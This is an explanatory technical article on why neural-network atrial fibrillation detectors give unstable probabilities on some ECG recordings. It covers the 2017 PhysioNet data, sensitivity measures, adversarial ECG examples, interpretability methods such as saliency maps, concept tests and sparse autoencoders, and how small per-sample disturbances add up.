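# Finding the inputs at which a neural network's atrial fibrillation probability is unstable

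## What does an atrial fibrillation network compute, and what counts as a corner case?

Atrial fibrillation (AF) is a heart rhythm disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart, the atria, quiver rather than contract together. About 50 million people were living with AF in 2020, and their risk of stroke is 2.4 times that of other people, according to the American guideline, ACC/AHA (2023). Doctors diagnose AF from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's voltage over time made with electrodes on the skin. Handheld recorders and watches now produce more ECGs than doctors can look at, so software often reads them first. Much of that software is a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training fits the weights to recordings that experts have labelled.

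For each new recording, the network returns a probability of AF. On some recordings that probability is unstable, meaning that a change too small for a cardiologist to notice moves it from near 0 to near 1. The developer does not know in advance which recordings these are. *Screening of Atrial Fibrillation using Wearable PPG Devices* (Alsuleman, Duncan and Thompson, 2025), a case study from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, points out that a missed case leaves a patient without the blood thinners that lower the risk of stroke, while a false alarm can put someone on drugs whose side effects include bleeding inside the skull.

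### AF on the ECG

In a normal rhythm, every heartbeat produces much the same shape on the electrocardiogram. Attia, Lerman and Friedman (2021), in *Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features*, describe its parts: a small P wave as the atria activate, a tall, narrow QRS complex as the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and a smoother T wave as the ventricles recover. The highest point of the QRS complex is the R peak, and the time between consecutive R peaks is the R-R interval.

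AF changes this picture in three ways, according to ACC/AHA: the R-R intervals become irregular, the distinct P waves disappear, and an irregular ripple of "fibrillatory waves" replaces them. The guideline requires a person to confirm the diagnosis by eye, whatever device made the recording. ESC (2024), the European guideline, also requires an ECG and does not accept a smartwatch's optical pulse signal (the photoplethysmogram, or PPG) as confirmation. A standard ECG has twelve leads, or viewpoints on the heart, and lasts 10 seconds. For devices with fewer leads, the usual requirement is 30 seconds of AF, which ESC says is based on consensus and limited evidence.

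PhysioNet (2017), a public archive of physiological recordings, described two approaches to detecting AF when it ran a competition on the task. Some programs look for the ripple and the absence of P waves, and others measure the spacing of the R peaks. The R peak is the largest feature on the tracing and survives a good deal of noise, whereas noise easily hides the small P wave. Spacing alone is not enough, because many other rhythms are also irregular, so the diagnosis in difficult cases depends on the faintest part of the signal.

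### From voltage samples to a verdict

A digital ECG is a list of voltages measured at regular intervals. The networks covered here are mostly convolutional. Their basic part is a filter, a short row of, say, sixteen weights. The program multiplies each of the first sixteen samples by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and a constant, and usually replaces a negative result with zero. Then it moves the filter along the recording and repeats the calculation. Each filter produces a new list, with high values wherever the voltage resembles the filter's shape. A layer has many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to the lists they produce. Most designs also shorten the lists along the way, so a number deep in the network depends on a long stretch of the recording.

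Attia and colleagues give the sizes for one such design. The input is ten seconds of a twelve-lead ECG, with 5,120 values per lead. The convolutional layers reduce this input to 640 numbers, called features, and a few further layers compute the output from them. Their networks estimated age and sex, but they note that the same structure can be used to find disease, with only the training labels changed. In *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Rajpurkar, Hannun and colleagues (2017) used a 34-layer network that returns a sequence of rhythm labels along the recording, whereas most AF networks return one answer for the whole recording.

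The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results. The sum is the log-odds *z*, which can be any number, positive or negative. A fixed formula squashes it into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, log-odds of 4.6 to 0.99, and log-odds of −4.6 to 0.01. A disturbance therefore has to raise the log-odds *z* by about 9 to move the AF probability of a recording from 0.01 to 0.99. If the network distinguishes several rhythms, it computes one score for each, and the log-odds of AF are the AF score minus the logarithm of the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the other classes. A disturbance can then raise the AF probability by lowering the score for a normal rhythm, even if the AF score stays the same.

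With two classes, the software reports AF when *p* exceeds a decision threshold. With more than two, it usually reports the most probable class, so it can report AF even when *p* is well below 0.5. Sigurthorsdottir, Van Zaen and colleagues (2020), in *ECG Classification with a Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, tuned their thresholds in a separate step after the network had produced its probabilities. Elul, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Meeting the unmet needs of clinicians from AI systems showcased for cardiology*, cite a review of medical imaging software in which many developers had set the threshold to 0.5 without giving a reason. They also warn that modern networks' probabilities often don't match how frequently AF occurs. If they did match, eight of every ten recordings that score 0.8 would show AF. A score of 0.99 is therefore not a measured frequency.

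### The 2017 recordings

Much of the work on unstable AF probabilities rests on one public collection, which came out of the 2017 competition that PhysioNet ran with the conference Computing in Cardiology. Clifford, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording*, describe how it came about. The company AliveCor donated 12,186 recordings that customers had made by holding an electrode in each hand. The organisers kept 3,658 of them hidden for scoring and released 8,528 for training:

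| Class | Recordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm | 5,076 | 59.5% |
| AF | 758 | 8.9% |
| Other rhythm | 2,415 | 28.3% |
| Too noisy to classify | 279 | 3.3% |

These counts come from the final revision of the labels. The competition's web page still lists the original counts, with 771 AF recordings and 46 noisy ones, so two studies of "the 2017 data" may have trained on slightly different labels. The classes are also so imbalanced that a program that labeled every recording "not AF" would be right 91% of the time.

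The recordings last from 9 to 61 seconds, typically 30, at 300 samples a second. The device passed frequencies between 0.5 and 40 hertz and voltages within 5 millivolts of zero. PhysioNet's *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* reproduces the header of recording A00003, which lists 18,000 samples (a full minute) and a scale of 1,000 units per millivolt, so one stored unit is one microvolt. A disturbance of "10" is therefore 10 microvolts, provided the developer has not rescaled the signal first. Saving the signal in this format rounds away any disturbance that stays below half a microvolt at every sample.

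A typical recording is a list of 9,000 numbers, or one point in a space of 9,000 dimensions, and the 8,528 labelled recordings cover that space very sparsely. Four teams tied for first place in the competition with a score of 0.83 out of 1. A conventional method using well-chosen measurements did as well as the deep networks. Clifford and colleagues took this as a sign that there may have been too few recordings for the more complex methods to gain an advantage.

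### Measuring sensitivity

Let *x* be a recording, *p*(*x*) the AF probability that the network computes for it, and Δ the set of disturbances that the tester allows. The sensitivity of the network at *x* is the largest change in probability that any of them causes:

$$S(x) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \left| \, p(x+\delta) - p(x) \, \right|.$$

If a recording scores 0.03 and the worst allowed disturbance raises its score to 0.96, then *S*(*x*) is 0.93. From here on, a corner case means a recording where *S*(*x*) is large even though Δ contains only small disturbances. A threshold of 0.5 or 0.8 would be defensible, but a tester should choose it before testing. A sensitive region is a connected set of inputs that are all corner cases.

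The formula for *S* does not include the decision threshold, so moving the threshold can change verdicts but not *S*. A recording that starts at a probability of 0.5 cannot have an *S* above 0.5, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1. *S* is a maximum over a huge set of disturbances, so trying some of them gives only a lower bound. Showing that *S* is no larger than the largest change found requires a proof.

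What counts as a corner case then depends on Δ, the set of allowed changes. The most common choice limits the change at each sample, for example to 10 microvolts. On ordinary ECG paper, where 1 millivolt is 10 millimetres high, that is 0.1 millimetres, about the thickness of the line. Another choice limits the total energy, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing each of 9,000 samples by 10 microvolts gives a total of about 950 microvolts. If the same total is concentrated in 30 consecutive samples, which last a tenth of a second, each sample can change by more than 170 microvolts. That is roughly the height and length of a P wave, so limiting only the total energy can allow changes that add or erase a P wave.

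The tester can instead allow a kind of recording fault, such as a drifting baseline or a poor contact, and limit its severity. The size of the change in each sample is then a poor guide to how severe the fault is. Many of the 2017 recordings are upside down because the customer had swapped hands, which alters nearly every value, but a cardiologist recognises the swap at a glance. Even a delay of one sample, three thousandths of a second, breaks the 10-microvolt cap, though no reader would see it. Where an R wave climbs a millivolt in 30 milliseconds, neighbouring samples differ by about 110 microvolts. Because *S*(*x*) depends on Δ as well as on the network, a value reported without Δ means very little.

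### Four meanings of "corner case"

Engineers use the phrase loosely, and at least four different things go by the name.

A recording can be rare, for example because the patient's rhythm hardly occurs in the training data or does not occur there at all. Elul and colleagues explain that a standard network still distributes its probability over the classes it was trained on and reports the highest, with no sign that none of them fits. (They trained a separate yes-or-no output for each rhythm, so that all of them can be negative.) The answer to a rare recording may be wrong without being unstable. A network can give an unfamiliar rhythm an AF probability of 0.97 and continue to do so under every disturbance tested.

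Competent readers can disagree about an ambiguous recording, and the 2017 collection documents this unusually well. Clifford and colleagues picked the 1,129 hidden recordings on which the best competing programs disagreed most, and had at least three of eight experts relabel each one without seeing the earlier label. Agreement beyond chance was 0.245, where 1 is perfect. For the 131 of these recordings classed as AF, only 283 of the experts' 718 votes (39%) were for AF. The organisers chose these recordings for being contentious, so the figures do not describe ordinary ECG reading, but they show that some recordings have no firm label against which to judge the network wrong. A sensible network would give such a recording an intermediate probability that changes gradually with the signal.

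Here, a corner case is a recording at which the network is locally unstable, as measured by *S*(*x*). Instability depends on the particular network. Retraining it from a different random start may change which recordings are unstable, but does not change how ambiguous a recording is.

Finally, an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, through a deliberate search, so that the network misclassifies it but a human reader would not change their verdict. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, made such examples from the 2017 data. They trained a 13-layer convolutional network that classified 88% of the test recordings correctly. They call this network the competition's winner, but the official ranking lists four other teams in first place. They then searched for small, smooth disturbances to the recordings and found one that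 changed the network's answer for 74% of the recordings it had classified correctly.

Adversarial examples and unstable recordings are related but different. An adversarial example is an altered signal, whereas *S* is a property of the original recording. A recording with a tiny *S* can still have an adversarial example, because a disturbance that moves the probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the classification at a threshold of 0.5. A recording can also be so unstable that ordinary noise in a second measurement changes its classification, without anyone searching for a disturbance that would do so.

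Under either size cap, a tester who may add a disturbance may also subtract it. So if a small change raises the atrial fibrillation probability for *x* from 0.03 to 0.96, the altered recording is also a corner case, because the reverse change brings the probability back down. Han and colleagues took one adversarial example, added random noise to it a thousand times, and smoothed and trimmed each result so that it stayed within the original limit. The network misclassified all thousand. This sample cannot prove that the network also misclassifies the inputs between them, but it makes it unlikely that the adversarial example was an isolated point.

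### When a small change ought to matter

A large *S*(*x*) is not always a fault. For example, a strip might have irregular beats and so much muscle noise that a reader can make out the atrial activity in only one place, a 40-microvolt bump before a QRS complex. If the bump is a P wave, the strip probably shows a normal rhythm with extra beats. Without the bump, most readers would lean towards AF. If the tester allows disturbances of up to 50 microvolts per sample, one of them erases the bump. Suppose this raises the network's AF probability from 0.2 to 0.8, so that *S*(*x*) is at least 0.6. This change is not an error, because a cardiologist who saw the altered strip would also have changed her mind.

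A tighter cap helps in this instance. At 10 microvolts, at least 30 of the P wave's 40 microvolts remain, so if the probability still jumps, the change in the P wave can't easily justify it. But P waves range in size down to the level of the noise, so for any cap, some recording will have a decisive P wave smaller than the cap. Ideally, testers would take the maximum only over disturbances that leave a competent reader's verdict unchanged. A search tries thousands of candidates, too many to show a cardiologist, so testers use a small cap as a stand-in and ask a reader about the worst cases afterwards.

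Sharp jumps can also come from the labelling rule. *R-R Interval Histogram-Based Deep Learning for 3-Class Atrial Fibrillation Screening*, a study of an ECG recorder built into a garment, used continuous recordings that a cardiologist labelled in 10-second windows. A window counted as AF if AF filled more than half of it. If a window contains 5.01 seconds of AF, sliding it by a few hundredths of a second can change the correct label, and the output of a network that has learned the rule perfectly must change too. A probability near 0.5 on both sides of the boundary would be more useful to a doctor.

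By contrast, Han and colleagues print a recording of a normal rhythm that the network classified as normal with 99% confidence. After a barely visible disturbance, the same network classified it as AF with 100% confidence, a change of more than 9 in the log-odds. Another recording's classification changed from AF to normal, both with 100% confidence. Neither recording has a borderline P wave or lies on a boundary between labels that would justify the change. Two specialists examined 250 pairs of original and altered recordings and judged, on average, that the two recordings belonged to the same class in 246.5 pairs.

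The test used only two readers, and they compared pairs of strips, which is easier than diagnosing each strip on its own. The same readers could also tell the altered recording from the original 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But noticing that a strip looks slightly off is very different from seeing a different rhythm, and I don't know what further evidence a defender of those scores could ask for.

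### Detecting AF and predicting it

The networks described so far detect AF that is present in the recording. Another kind uses an ECG with a normal rhythm to estimate whether the patient has AF at other times. Physics World's *Artificial intelligence helps detect atrial fibrillation* covered the best-known early example, a Mayo Clinic network published in *The Lancet* in 2019. Peter Noseworthy and colleagues used nearly 650,000 ECGs from more than 181,000 patients, all of whom had at least one 10-second recording with a normal rhythm. The network identified patients with known AF with 79% accuracy from one such recording and 83% accuracy from several recordings of the same patient. In a comment on the study, Jeroen Hendriks of the University of Adelaide cautioned that the network had identified AF retrospectively and had not yet predicted it. Elul and colleagues later trained a network on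 a similar task, using ECG segments that a cardiologist had marked as normal, from patients with an intermittent rhythm disorder.

A tester can define *S*(*x*) and search for large values in the same way for predictors, but the results are harder to judge. A cardiologist can check a jump in a detector's score by comparing the original and disturbed strips to see whether the rhythm changed. This doesn't work for a predictor, because both strips look normal. Noseworthy said that the ECGs in his study share no single pattern, and that the network picks up many subtle patterns that cardiologists would dismiss as mild abnormalities.

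The score is an estimate from the evidence in the recording, and noise added on a computer can destroy that evidence without changing the patient. A large jump in the score is therefore not always an error. If the telltale sign of AF is a 10-microvolt distortion in the P wave, a 10-microvolt disturbance can remove it, and the score should then fall. No human reader can tell whether that happened or whether the network responded to something meaningless. A developer can still require that two recordings taken a minute apart receive similar scores. That tests whether the score is repeatable, but not which of two different scores is better.

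## Why do the trained weights not tell a tester which recordings to try?

A tester can find the inputs most likely to cause trouble in an ordinary program by reading its code. For example, a program might report AF when the R-R intervals vary by more than 15% and the average P wave is lower than 30 microvolts. These two conditions divide all possible recordings into four classes, and in partition testing the tester tries at least one recording from each. Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of such classes, for instance by typing "less than" where they meant "at most", so the tester also tries values just on either side of each limit, such as 14.9% and 15.1%, or 29 and 31 microvolts. This is called boundary value analysis, and with it a dozen well-chosen recordings can exercise every decision in the program.

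Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, say that testers can also use both methods on neural networks, but that most developers only measure accuracy on a held-back test set. One difficulty is that a network's code contains no statement about P waves or intervals. Pei, Wang and colleagues explain in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* that programmers write their decision logic into statements, whereas training puts it into the weights, and any single input runs every statement in the network's code. A network does still have branches, because each unit (one filter at one position in the recording) usually replaces a negative result with zero, and a tester can work out at which inputs the result changes sign.

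### A network small enough to read

In a toy network, boundary value analysis works perfectly. Its inputs are two measurements instead of a waveform: beat irregularity *r* and P-wave visibility *q*, each between 0 and 1. Let *d* = *r* − *q*, which is large when the beats are irregular and the P waves are hard to see. The network has two hidden units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and computes the log-odds *z* from them:

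$$h_1=\max(0,\,d),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,d-0.1),\qquad z=-4+80\,(h_1-h_2).$$

The first unit switches on at *d* = 0 and the second at *d* = 0.1, so there are three cases:

| *d* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Log-odds *z* | AF probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 0 to 0.1 | *d* | 0 | −4 + 80*d* | 0.018 to 0.982 |
| Above 0.1 | *d* | *d* − 0.1 | 4 | 0.982 |

The whole change happens as *d* goes from 0 to 0.1. A tester who has read the weights knows to compare an input such as *r* = 0.50, *q* = 0.51, which scores 0.018, with its neighbour *r* = 0.56, *q* = 0.45, which scores 0.982.

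The tester can also calculate the sensitivity *S* at every input from the weights. Suppose the tester allows *r* and *q* to change by up to 0.05 each, so that *d* can change by up to 0.1. At *d* = 0, raising *r* and lowering *q* takes the probability from 0.018 to 0.982, so *S* is 0.964. Similar arithmetic shows that *S* is at least 0.48 wherever *d* is between −0.05 and 0.15, and lower everywhere else. This sensitive region is a diagonal strip across the square of possible inputs, and the tester has mapped it without running the network. A cardiologist still has to judge whether such a sudden change in probability is reasonable there.

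### How the number of pieces grows

In each row of the table, the log-odds are a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The part of the input space that a row covers is called a linear piece, and the toy network has three. Any network built only from weighted sums and units like these consists of linear pieces, with a unit switching on or off at each boundary between them. A real AF network has too many pieces for a tester to list them all and pick out the steep ones.

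*A Comprehensive Explanation Framework for Biomedical Time Series Classification* (Ivaturi, Gadaleta and colleagues, 2021) examines a network with 14 convolutional layers, trained on the 2017 recordings. Its first layer applies 32 filters at 4,500 positions each, so that layer has 144,000 units. Each filter moves along the recording two samples at a time, so at nearly every position it covers two new samples. Someone constructing a signal from left to right could choose those samples to make each result positive or negative. If negative results become zero, as is usual, one filter therefore divides the space of possible signals into about 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ pieces, a number with more than 1,300 digits.

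Almost all of those signals look nothing like an ECG, and a tester cares only about signals close to real recordings. A disturbance of at most 10 microvolts per sample can switch only the units whose results were already close to zero. But if even 50 units can switch independently around one recording, they create 2⁵⁰ pieces, about a million billion. A computer that checked a million pieces per second would need 36 years to check them all.

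Further layers multiply the pieces, because they bend a function that earlier layers have already bent. Two units can fold the number line between 0 and 1 in half:

$$t(x)=2\max(0,\,x)-4\max(0,\,x-0.5).$$

As *x* goes from 0 to 1, *t* rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which makes two pieces. If a second identical pair takes *t* as its input, its output rises and falls twice, which makes four. Twenty pairs in sequence use 40 units and make 2²⁰ pieces, more than a million. In a single layer, with every unit taking the same single number as input, 40 units could make at most 41. The layer sizes give only an upper limit on the number of pieces. Training does not optimize for this folding pattern, and a trained network may have far fewer.

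Most of the boundaries are also harmless. In the toy network, each unit controls a large part of the slope, so both switching points are worth testing. When one of 144,000 units switches, the slope may change by only a tiny fraction, and the probability is practically the same on both sides of the boundary. A tester who tried values on both sides of every boundary would spend nearly all the effort where the probability barely changes. The probability is sensitive where many small changes in slope add up in the same direction, and a tester can't find those places from any single unit's switching point.

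### Why single weights are a poor guide

A tester cannot rely on large weights to detect steepness, because the steepness of any network of this kind can be spread over several layers of moderate weights. Looking for large weights works in the toy network, where the 80 in the formula for *z* is the slope. But multiplying everything that enters the two hidden units by 8, so that they become max(0, 8*d*) and max(0, 8*d* − 0.8), and changing the 80 to 10 leaves the log-odds exactly the same for every input, although the largest weight is now only 10.

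The effects of different weights also cancel. The first hidden unit alone would make the log-odds keep rising, but they level off at *d* = 0.1 because the second unit adds an equal and opposite slope. In a deep network, a change in a first-layer weight affects the output through a huge number of paths, and its effect is the sum over those paths, each with its own product of later weights. A unit that outputs zero blocks every path through it, and the recording determines which units output zero, so the same weight can matter a great deal for one recording and not at all for another.

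Some numbers stored in a model file have no effect on the model's output. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* (Mishra, Adam and colleagues, 2026) presents an AF detector that has 14,072,321 weights and reads twelve-lead ECGs. The released file contains another 2,888,704 weights that the calculation never uses.

Reading unit by unit also fails because a single unit can respond to several kinds of features. Researchers first hoped that each unit would stand for one recognisable thing, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The leading explanation for why units do not is superposition: a layer can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units, provided that only a few features are present at a time. In an AF network, one unit might respond both to a notched P wave and to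 a certain kind of muscle noise. A tester who labelled it "P wave" would wrongly predict which disturbances affect it.

What a tester learns about one set of weights may not hold for another. Mishra and colleagues trained their architecture twice under nearly identical settings and compared the two networks by AUC, the chance that a random AF recording scores higher than a random recording without AF. The AUCs differed by up to 0.022 on one collection and 0.008 on another. These differences are small, but they reveal little about how similar the networks are inside. Swapping the toy network's two hidden units, along with their output weights, changes the list of weights without changing any output. Networks of similar accuracy can also rely on different parts of the signal. *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations* describes an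 AF network with two branches, one for the shape of the waves and one for rhythm. Pretraining the shape branch to find P waves shifted the parts of the ECG that contributed most to its output towards the P waves. The paper calls the accuracy of the different versions comparable to the original network's, although it ranged widely, from 85.7% to 95.2%.

### What is missing is a summary

The weights determine the network's output for every possible recording, and therefore also *S* for every recording and every set of allowed disturbances. With unlimited computing time, a tester could use the weights alone to work out which recordings to try. In practice, this can take too much work, just as it can be impractical to find the two large prime factors of a number even though the number determines them completely. The tester lacks a description of the network that is short enough to use and accurate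 enough to trust.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. A tester of an AF network needs less. A rule that picked out most of the recordings with a high *S*, with less computation than searching around each one, would be enough, even if it explained nothing else. Software can also calculate guaranteed limits on the output directly from the weights for a small enough neighbourhood, but someone must first choose the neighbourhood.

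Researchers have studied what AF networks respond to for years, but most of them wanted to know which parts of an ECG influence the output and whether cardiologists use the same parts. To choose recordings, a tester needs to know how abruptly the output changes.

### Erasing parts of the recording

Ivaturi and colleagues ran an early and thorough study of this kind. Their network classified 84% of the 2017 recordings correctly and recognised 80% of the AF recordings. They divided each R-R interval into eight equal segments, so that the P wave usually fell within one, and replaced one segment at a time with a straight line. They also made the rhythm regular by stretching or compressing every interval to the recording's median length. In a second series of tests, they replaced a segment or the rhythm with another patient's.

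Evening out the rhythm had by far the largest effect of any single feature, lowering the share of AF recordings that the network classified as AF by 65.7 percentage points, from 80% to about 14%. (The paper's text gives the remainder as 34 in 100, but its figures for the separate classes match its overall figure only if the drop is in percentage points.) Erasing the P-wave segment raised the share by 4.9 points, and inserting another patient's segment, which often added a P wave, lowered it by 17.6 points. Both changes are in the direction a cardiologist would expect.

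These are real effects on the output, but of very large changes to the recording. Evening out an AF rhythm can move beats by a tenth of a second or more, which any reader would notice. The size of the effect doesn't show whether the probability fell gradually along the way or all at once. To see why, compare the toy network with a gentler version:

$$z=-4+16\,\big(\max(0,\,d+0.2)-\max(0,\,d-0.3)\big).$$

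In the gentler network, the log-odds still rise from −4 to 4, but over a range of 0.5 instead of 0.1. For a clear case of AF, with *r* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2, erasing the irregularity by setting *r* to 0 lowers the probability from 0.982 to 0.018 in both networks, so the erasing test cannot distinguish them. But if *r* and *q* may each change by at most 0.05, the largest possible change in probability is 0.96 in the original network and 0.38 in the gentler one.

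Mishra and colleagues added a control that the earlier study lacked. They blanked out the stretch before each QRS complex where a P wave would be, in all twelve leads, and compared this with blanking out the same total duration at random positions. Blanking the P-wave stretch lowered the AUC by 0.268, against 0.014 for the control. The share of AF recordings that the network detected fell by 67 percentage points, against 11 for the control. So the location of the missing signal matters, not just the amount, although the effect was about 19 times the control's when measured by AUC and only about 6 times when measured by the share of AF recordings detected.

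Erasing the P-wave stretch of AF recordings had opposite effects in the two studies, making Ivaturi's network report AF slightly more often and Mishra's far less often. In AF, that stretch contains fibrillatory waves instead of a P wave, so a network can treat a blank there either as a missing P wave, which suggests AF, or as missing fibrillatory waves, which suggests no AF. Ivaturi and colleagues also replaced each segment with a straight line between its endpoints, because filling it with zeros can create sudden steps that might themselves affect the output. The networks, the number of leads and the data differ as well, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. A developer can't assume that a result about P waves in one AF network holds for another.

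### Maps and gradients

The most common kind of explanation colours the ECG according to how much each part contributes to the output. *Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter Detection Using Deep Learning* reports that such maps highlight missing or distorted P waves and irregular intervals. In *Toward Trustworthiness of Deep Learning Models for 12-Lead ECGs*, Bender (2023) averaged the contributions over whole collections instead of choosing single strips, and found that missing P waves stood out in AF on every data set she tried. Even a correct map can be ambiguous. *Transfer Learning to Focus Self-Learning AI on Rhythm Improves Interpretability* reports that maps for the two-branch network's rhythm branch highlighted QRS complexes, but explains that this did not settle whether the shape of the complexes mattered or only their timing.

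The colour scale is also a problem for a tester, because Mishra and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 within its recording. Two recordings that are sensitive in the same places therefore get maps that look identical, even if the probability is a hundred times more sensitive in one than in the other. The rescaling makes sense for showing which part of a strip matters most, but it removes the differences in sensitivity between recordings that would identify a corner case.

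Some maps start from the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each sample. The gradient measures steepness, so it comes closer to what the tester wants. Ivaturi and colleagues used a variant that sets negative values to zero at each step of the calculation, which makes the pictures cleaner, but the numbers are no longer the true slopes. Even a true gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of one recording. In the original toy network, the gradient at *d* = −0.01 is exactly zero because the input lies on a flat piece. A tester who ranked inputs by gradient would put this one last, even though increasing *d* by 0.1 raises the probability from 0.018 to 0.961.

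Mishra and colleagues also used integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight path from an all-zero signal to the recording. Deleting the 10% of time points with the highest totals lowered the AUC by 0.072, compared with 0.010 for random deletion, so the method finds time points that the network depends on. But the path is far longer than any small disturbance, and they sampled it at 16 points. A jump confined to a hundredth of the path could easily fall between two of those points.

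### Concepts inside the network

Other studies look at the hidden layers instead of the recording. *Distilling knowledge from AI models used to detect heart conditions* (Wolff, Ammar and Demler, 2026), a conference abstract, applies concept relevance propagation to an AF network. The method works backwards from the AF score, dividing it among the units of each layer in proportion to their contributions. Following one unit at a time shows which parts of the ECG that unit used, and averaging over many recordings shows which units matter most for AF. The network had an AUC of 0.96, and keeping only the 25 most relevant units of its last layer, fewer than 1 in 200, raised the AUC by 0.01.

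A final sum of 25 terms is short enough to read, but each of the 25 units is the result of all the layers before it. Those layers remained in place and are as hard to interpret as before. A clinical expert who examined the intermediate units found that they often combine several medical concepts.

Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, chose three concepts first and then looked for them in the network. The concepts were irregular beat timing, abnormal (ectopic) beats, and closeness to a change of rhythm. They trained a compact convolutional network on day-long recordings from 84 patients, cut into 10-second windows, and it reached an AUC of 0.976 on patients excluded from training. For each concept at each of three depths in the network, they took up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without, and fitted a direction that separates the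 hidden values of the two groups. They then measured the share of test windows in which a step in that direction raises the AF score, and compared it with the share for directions fitted to random labels. They repeated the procedure 200 times with fresh samples.

Irregular beats are more common in AF, so a direction for "irregular" might really be a direction for "AF". To guard against this, the researchers fitted the directions again using only windows without AF. Six of the nine results stayed the same, one changed sign, one lost statistical significance and one gained it. Then they retrained the network from four more random seeds, with the same patients and settings, and repeated the controlled test on each. The table gives the number of networks, out of five, in which the concept significantly raised or lowered the AF score:

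| Concept | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular beat timing | 5 raised | 2 raised, 2 lowered, 1 unclear | 3 raised, 2 unclear |
| Abnormal beats | 5 raised | 3 raised, 2 lowered | 4 raised, 1 unclear |
| Closeness to a rhythm change | 2 raised, 3 lowered | 4 lowered, 1 unclear | 2 raised, 2 lowered, 1 unclear |

Jennah and colleagues count three results as replicated, four as reversed and two as inconclusive. However, their rule for replication requires a significant result in all five networks, and the middle-layer result for rhythm changes was significant in only four. Under a strict reading, only the two early-layer results in the first column with five matching networks replicate. The researchers stress that five networks of one design can show that reversals happen, but not how often.

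A reversal is a problem for anyone who wants to explain the network to a doctor. If irregular timing raises the AF output in one copy and lowers it in another, though both learned the same task from the same patients, the explanation applies only to a particular copy of the network, not to its design. A more basic limitation for the tester is that the concept score measures how often a step in the concept's direction raises the AF output, but not by how much, so a window where the probability barely changes counts the same as one where it jumps. The step is also a change to the network's hidden values, and there may be no small change to the recording that produces it.

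Different networks seem to rely on fairly similar broad parts of an ECG, with some exceptions, but they differ more in the details of how they use those parts. *Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification* describes replacing the main part of an ECG classifier with a different design, after which the maps for the same example recordings highlighted similar features. Ivaturi and colleagues compared three designs with accuracies between 82% and 85%. Two relied on the segments and the rhythm in much the same way, but in the third the presence of a P wave increased the AF score, which makes no medical sense.

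### Separating the mixed features

The most direct way to deal with superposition is to separate the features again. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's hidden values from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. If this method succeeds, each dictionary entry has one meaning, even though each unit in the first network has several. *CADENCE* (2026) applies the method to ECG foundation models, which are large networks that learn from many recordings before a developer adapts them to a task such as AF detection. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders of matched size to compare how interpretable these models are.

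Sharkey and colleagues list the weaknesses of these dictionaries, mostly from experience with language models. A dictionary rebuilds the hidden values only approximately. When researchers put a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The approximation is a serious problem for a tester because a disturbance that flips the verdict might act through the part of the hidden values that the dictionary leaves out. Much of this error is predictable from the hidden values themselves, so it isn't pure noise. The features also depend on the data used to build the dictionary.

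The dictionaries also describe the values that pass through the network, not the weights that compute them. Sharkey and colleagues see this imbalance across the field. Suppose a dictionary isolates a clean "P wave present" feature in an AF network, and a cardiologist confirms it on a thousand strips. The earlier layers could still switch that feature from fully off to fully on as the bump before the QRS complex grows from 38 to 42 microvolts. If few of the strips have a bump in that range, the cardiologist's check will not reveal the switch.

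## How can a change of a few microvolts move the predicted probability so far?

Researchers have offered several explanations of how a change of a few microvolts per sample can raise the AF probability from 0.02 to 0.98, an increase of 7.8 in the log-odds. Most come from work on image classifiers, whose inputs are pixels instead of voltage samples, so we need separate evidence that they apply to AF networks.

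### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, begin with a model simpler than a network, in which the log-odds are one weighted sum of the inputs. Changing sample *i* by δᵢ changes the log-odds by *w*ᵢδᵢ. If no sample may change by more than ε, the most damaging choice is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative. Every product is then positive, and the total shift is

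$$\Delta z=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\,m\,n,$$

where *n* is the number of samples and *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

For example, ten seconds of a single-lead ECG at 300 samples a second has 3,000 samples. Suppose the average weight is 0.00026 per microvolt (a figure chosen for illustration), the cap is 10 microvolts and the recording starts at a probability of 0.02:

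| Samples changed by 10 microvolts | Shift in log-odds | New AF probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0026 | 0.02 |
| All 3,000, signs chosen at random | typically 0.14 up or down | 0.017 or 0.023 |
| All 3,000, every sign chosen against the network | 7.8 | 0.98 |

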